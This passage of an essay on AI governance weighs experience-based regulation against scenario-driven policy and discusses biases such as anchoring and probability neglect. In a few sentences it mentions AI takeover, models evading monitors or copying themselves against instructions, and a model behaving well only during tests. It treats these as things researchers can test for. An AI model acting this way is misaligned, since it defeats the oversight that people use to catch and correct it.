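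Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three scenarios treat the future as largely fixed unless people adopt the writer's remedy, which leaves governments with too few options. They find the same assumption in law. A 2023 US executive order based its threshold for regulation on the amount of computation used to train a model, which assumes that more computation means more danger. The EU's AI Act sorts systems into risk categories in advance, although a "low-risk" system can do serious harm in the wrong setting.

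They would prefer governments to start from what AI actually does. Officials would collect cases of harm and benefit, compensate victims, try out policies on a small scale, and revise them as results came in. They call this "pragmatic" governance. Here the word describes a method, which a government could use in an optimistic, middling or catastrophic future.

The criticism of the three texts is partly unfair. A prediction that AI will cause a disaster unless governments act assumes that governments can change the outcome. DAIR even insists that people can refuse to build a technology. Oldenburg and Papyshev chose only one text for each group and acknowledge that they don't explain how such ideas reach policymakers. Their study shows that some laws and some stories share assumptions, but the laws might have looked the same without the stories.

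Their case for learning from experience is stronger. Many harms from AI, such as biased hiring decisions, occur often and on a small scale. Officials can count them and replace a failed policy before the damage becomes enormous. For these harms, a register of real cases would probably help a regulator more than another scenario.

The main objection is that some harms cannot be corrected after they are observed. If people permanently lose control of a superintelligence, nobody will be able to revise the policy. Oldenburg and Papyshev reply that their approach allows for precaution, because officials can debate a worst case as a hypothesis and test it against other evidence, as long as it isn't the main basis for policy. They give the example of American nuclear regulators, who changed their rules after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima and also used models of accidents that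 had not happened. They add that most AI failures so far have been visible and correctable.

The nuclear example supports the objection about as much as it supports the reply. Regulators could learn from Three Mile Island because the accident caused no known deaths and was small enough to recover from. Oldenburg and Papyshev recognise this difference and leave open whether the comparison holds.

A reasonable compromise is to look for the steps that lead to a catastrophe. Nobody can safely observe an AI taking over the world, but researchers can test whether a model evades its monitors or copies itself when told not to. Researchers still need a scenario first to know which steps to look for. This approach doesn't fully answer the objection, because an AI that behaved well only during tests would leave no warning in the results.

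### How scenarios can mislead officials

A scenario can change a decision even when it is poor evidence for that decision. After reading *The Cobra Event*, a thriller about a biological attack, President Clinton increased spending on defences against biological weapons. Montgomery and Nelson note that the novel's premise was biologically implausible, though the spending may have been sensible anyway.

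Montgomery and Nelson explain several biases that make this more likely, including anchoring, in which an official's first estimate influences all the later ones. If the first scenario an official reads has AGI arriving in 2027, then 2032 may seem late, whatever the evidence. Anchoring is most likely when planners use a single scenario, but officials with several often settle on one. Governments can cause the problem themselves by commissioning a study of one future, which then starts to look more likely than those that weren't studied.

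A second bias is availability. People judge an event as more likely when they can easily recall or imagine something like it. With AI, this can make officials focus on systems that already exist and overlook more disruptive ones.

Strong emotion causes a third problem, "probability neglect", in which frightened people respond to how terrible an outcome would be and largely ignore how likely it is. Montgomery and Nelson give the example of the "one percent doctrine", under which American officials treated a 1 percent chance of a serious threat as a certainty. The doctrine contributed to their fixation on Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. In the earlier example of a government with a new AGI, a 1 percent chance of catastrophe makes immediate deployment the best option, with an expected score of about 66. An official who treated the 1 percent as a certainty would choose delay, which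 scores about 25.

AI writing tools could strengthen this emotional effect. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, built an AI system that helps people write stories about their own lives under different policy futures. Participants supplied the feelings in these stories, with the AI mostly adding concrete details. Writing such a story made a risk feel closer than a short standard description did, by 0.36 standard deviations on one topic and 0.38 on another. An effect of that size would move an average participant to about the 64th percentile. This could help people take a neglected danger seriously, but the same system could make an improbable catastrophe feel just as personal.

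Montgomery and Nelson recommend that governments commission a varied set of scenarios, including some ordinary ones, and have experts write them. Officials should say when an idea comes from fiction, so that others can check it. They should also keep existing threats in view and avoid treating any one scenario as typical. This advice is sensible and would help against optimistic scenarios as well as frightening ones.

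They also advise writers to change as little as possible about the expected future, and to avoid assuming major technological disruptions or machine learning methods that do not exist yet. An official who had followed this rule strictly in 2020 would probably have rejected an accurate description of AI in 2026. Kokotajlo's 2021 story was valuable largely because it described abilities that no system had then. A better rule would allow large changes but require the writer to explain each one, as the tests of plausibility do.

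The American transport workshops suggest some further precautions. Officials can write down their preferred policy before they see any scenario, which makes it harder to forget what they used to think. Each group can study a different scenario in the morning, then the groups can challenge one another in the afternoon and look for policies that work in most of the scenarios. A year later, the organisers could compare the officials' original preferences with what the department did. Similar departments that had not yet held the exercise could serve as a control group.
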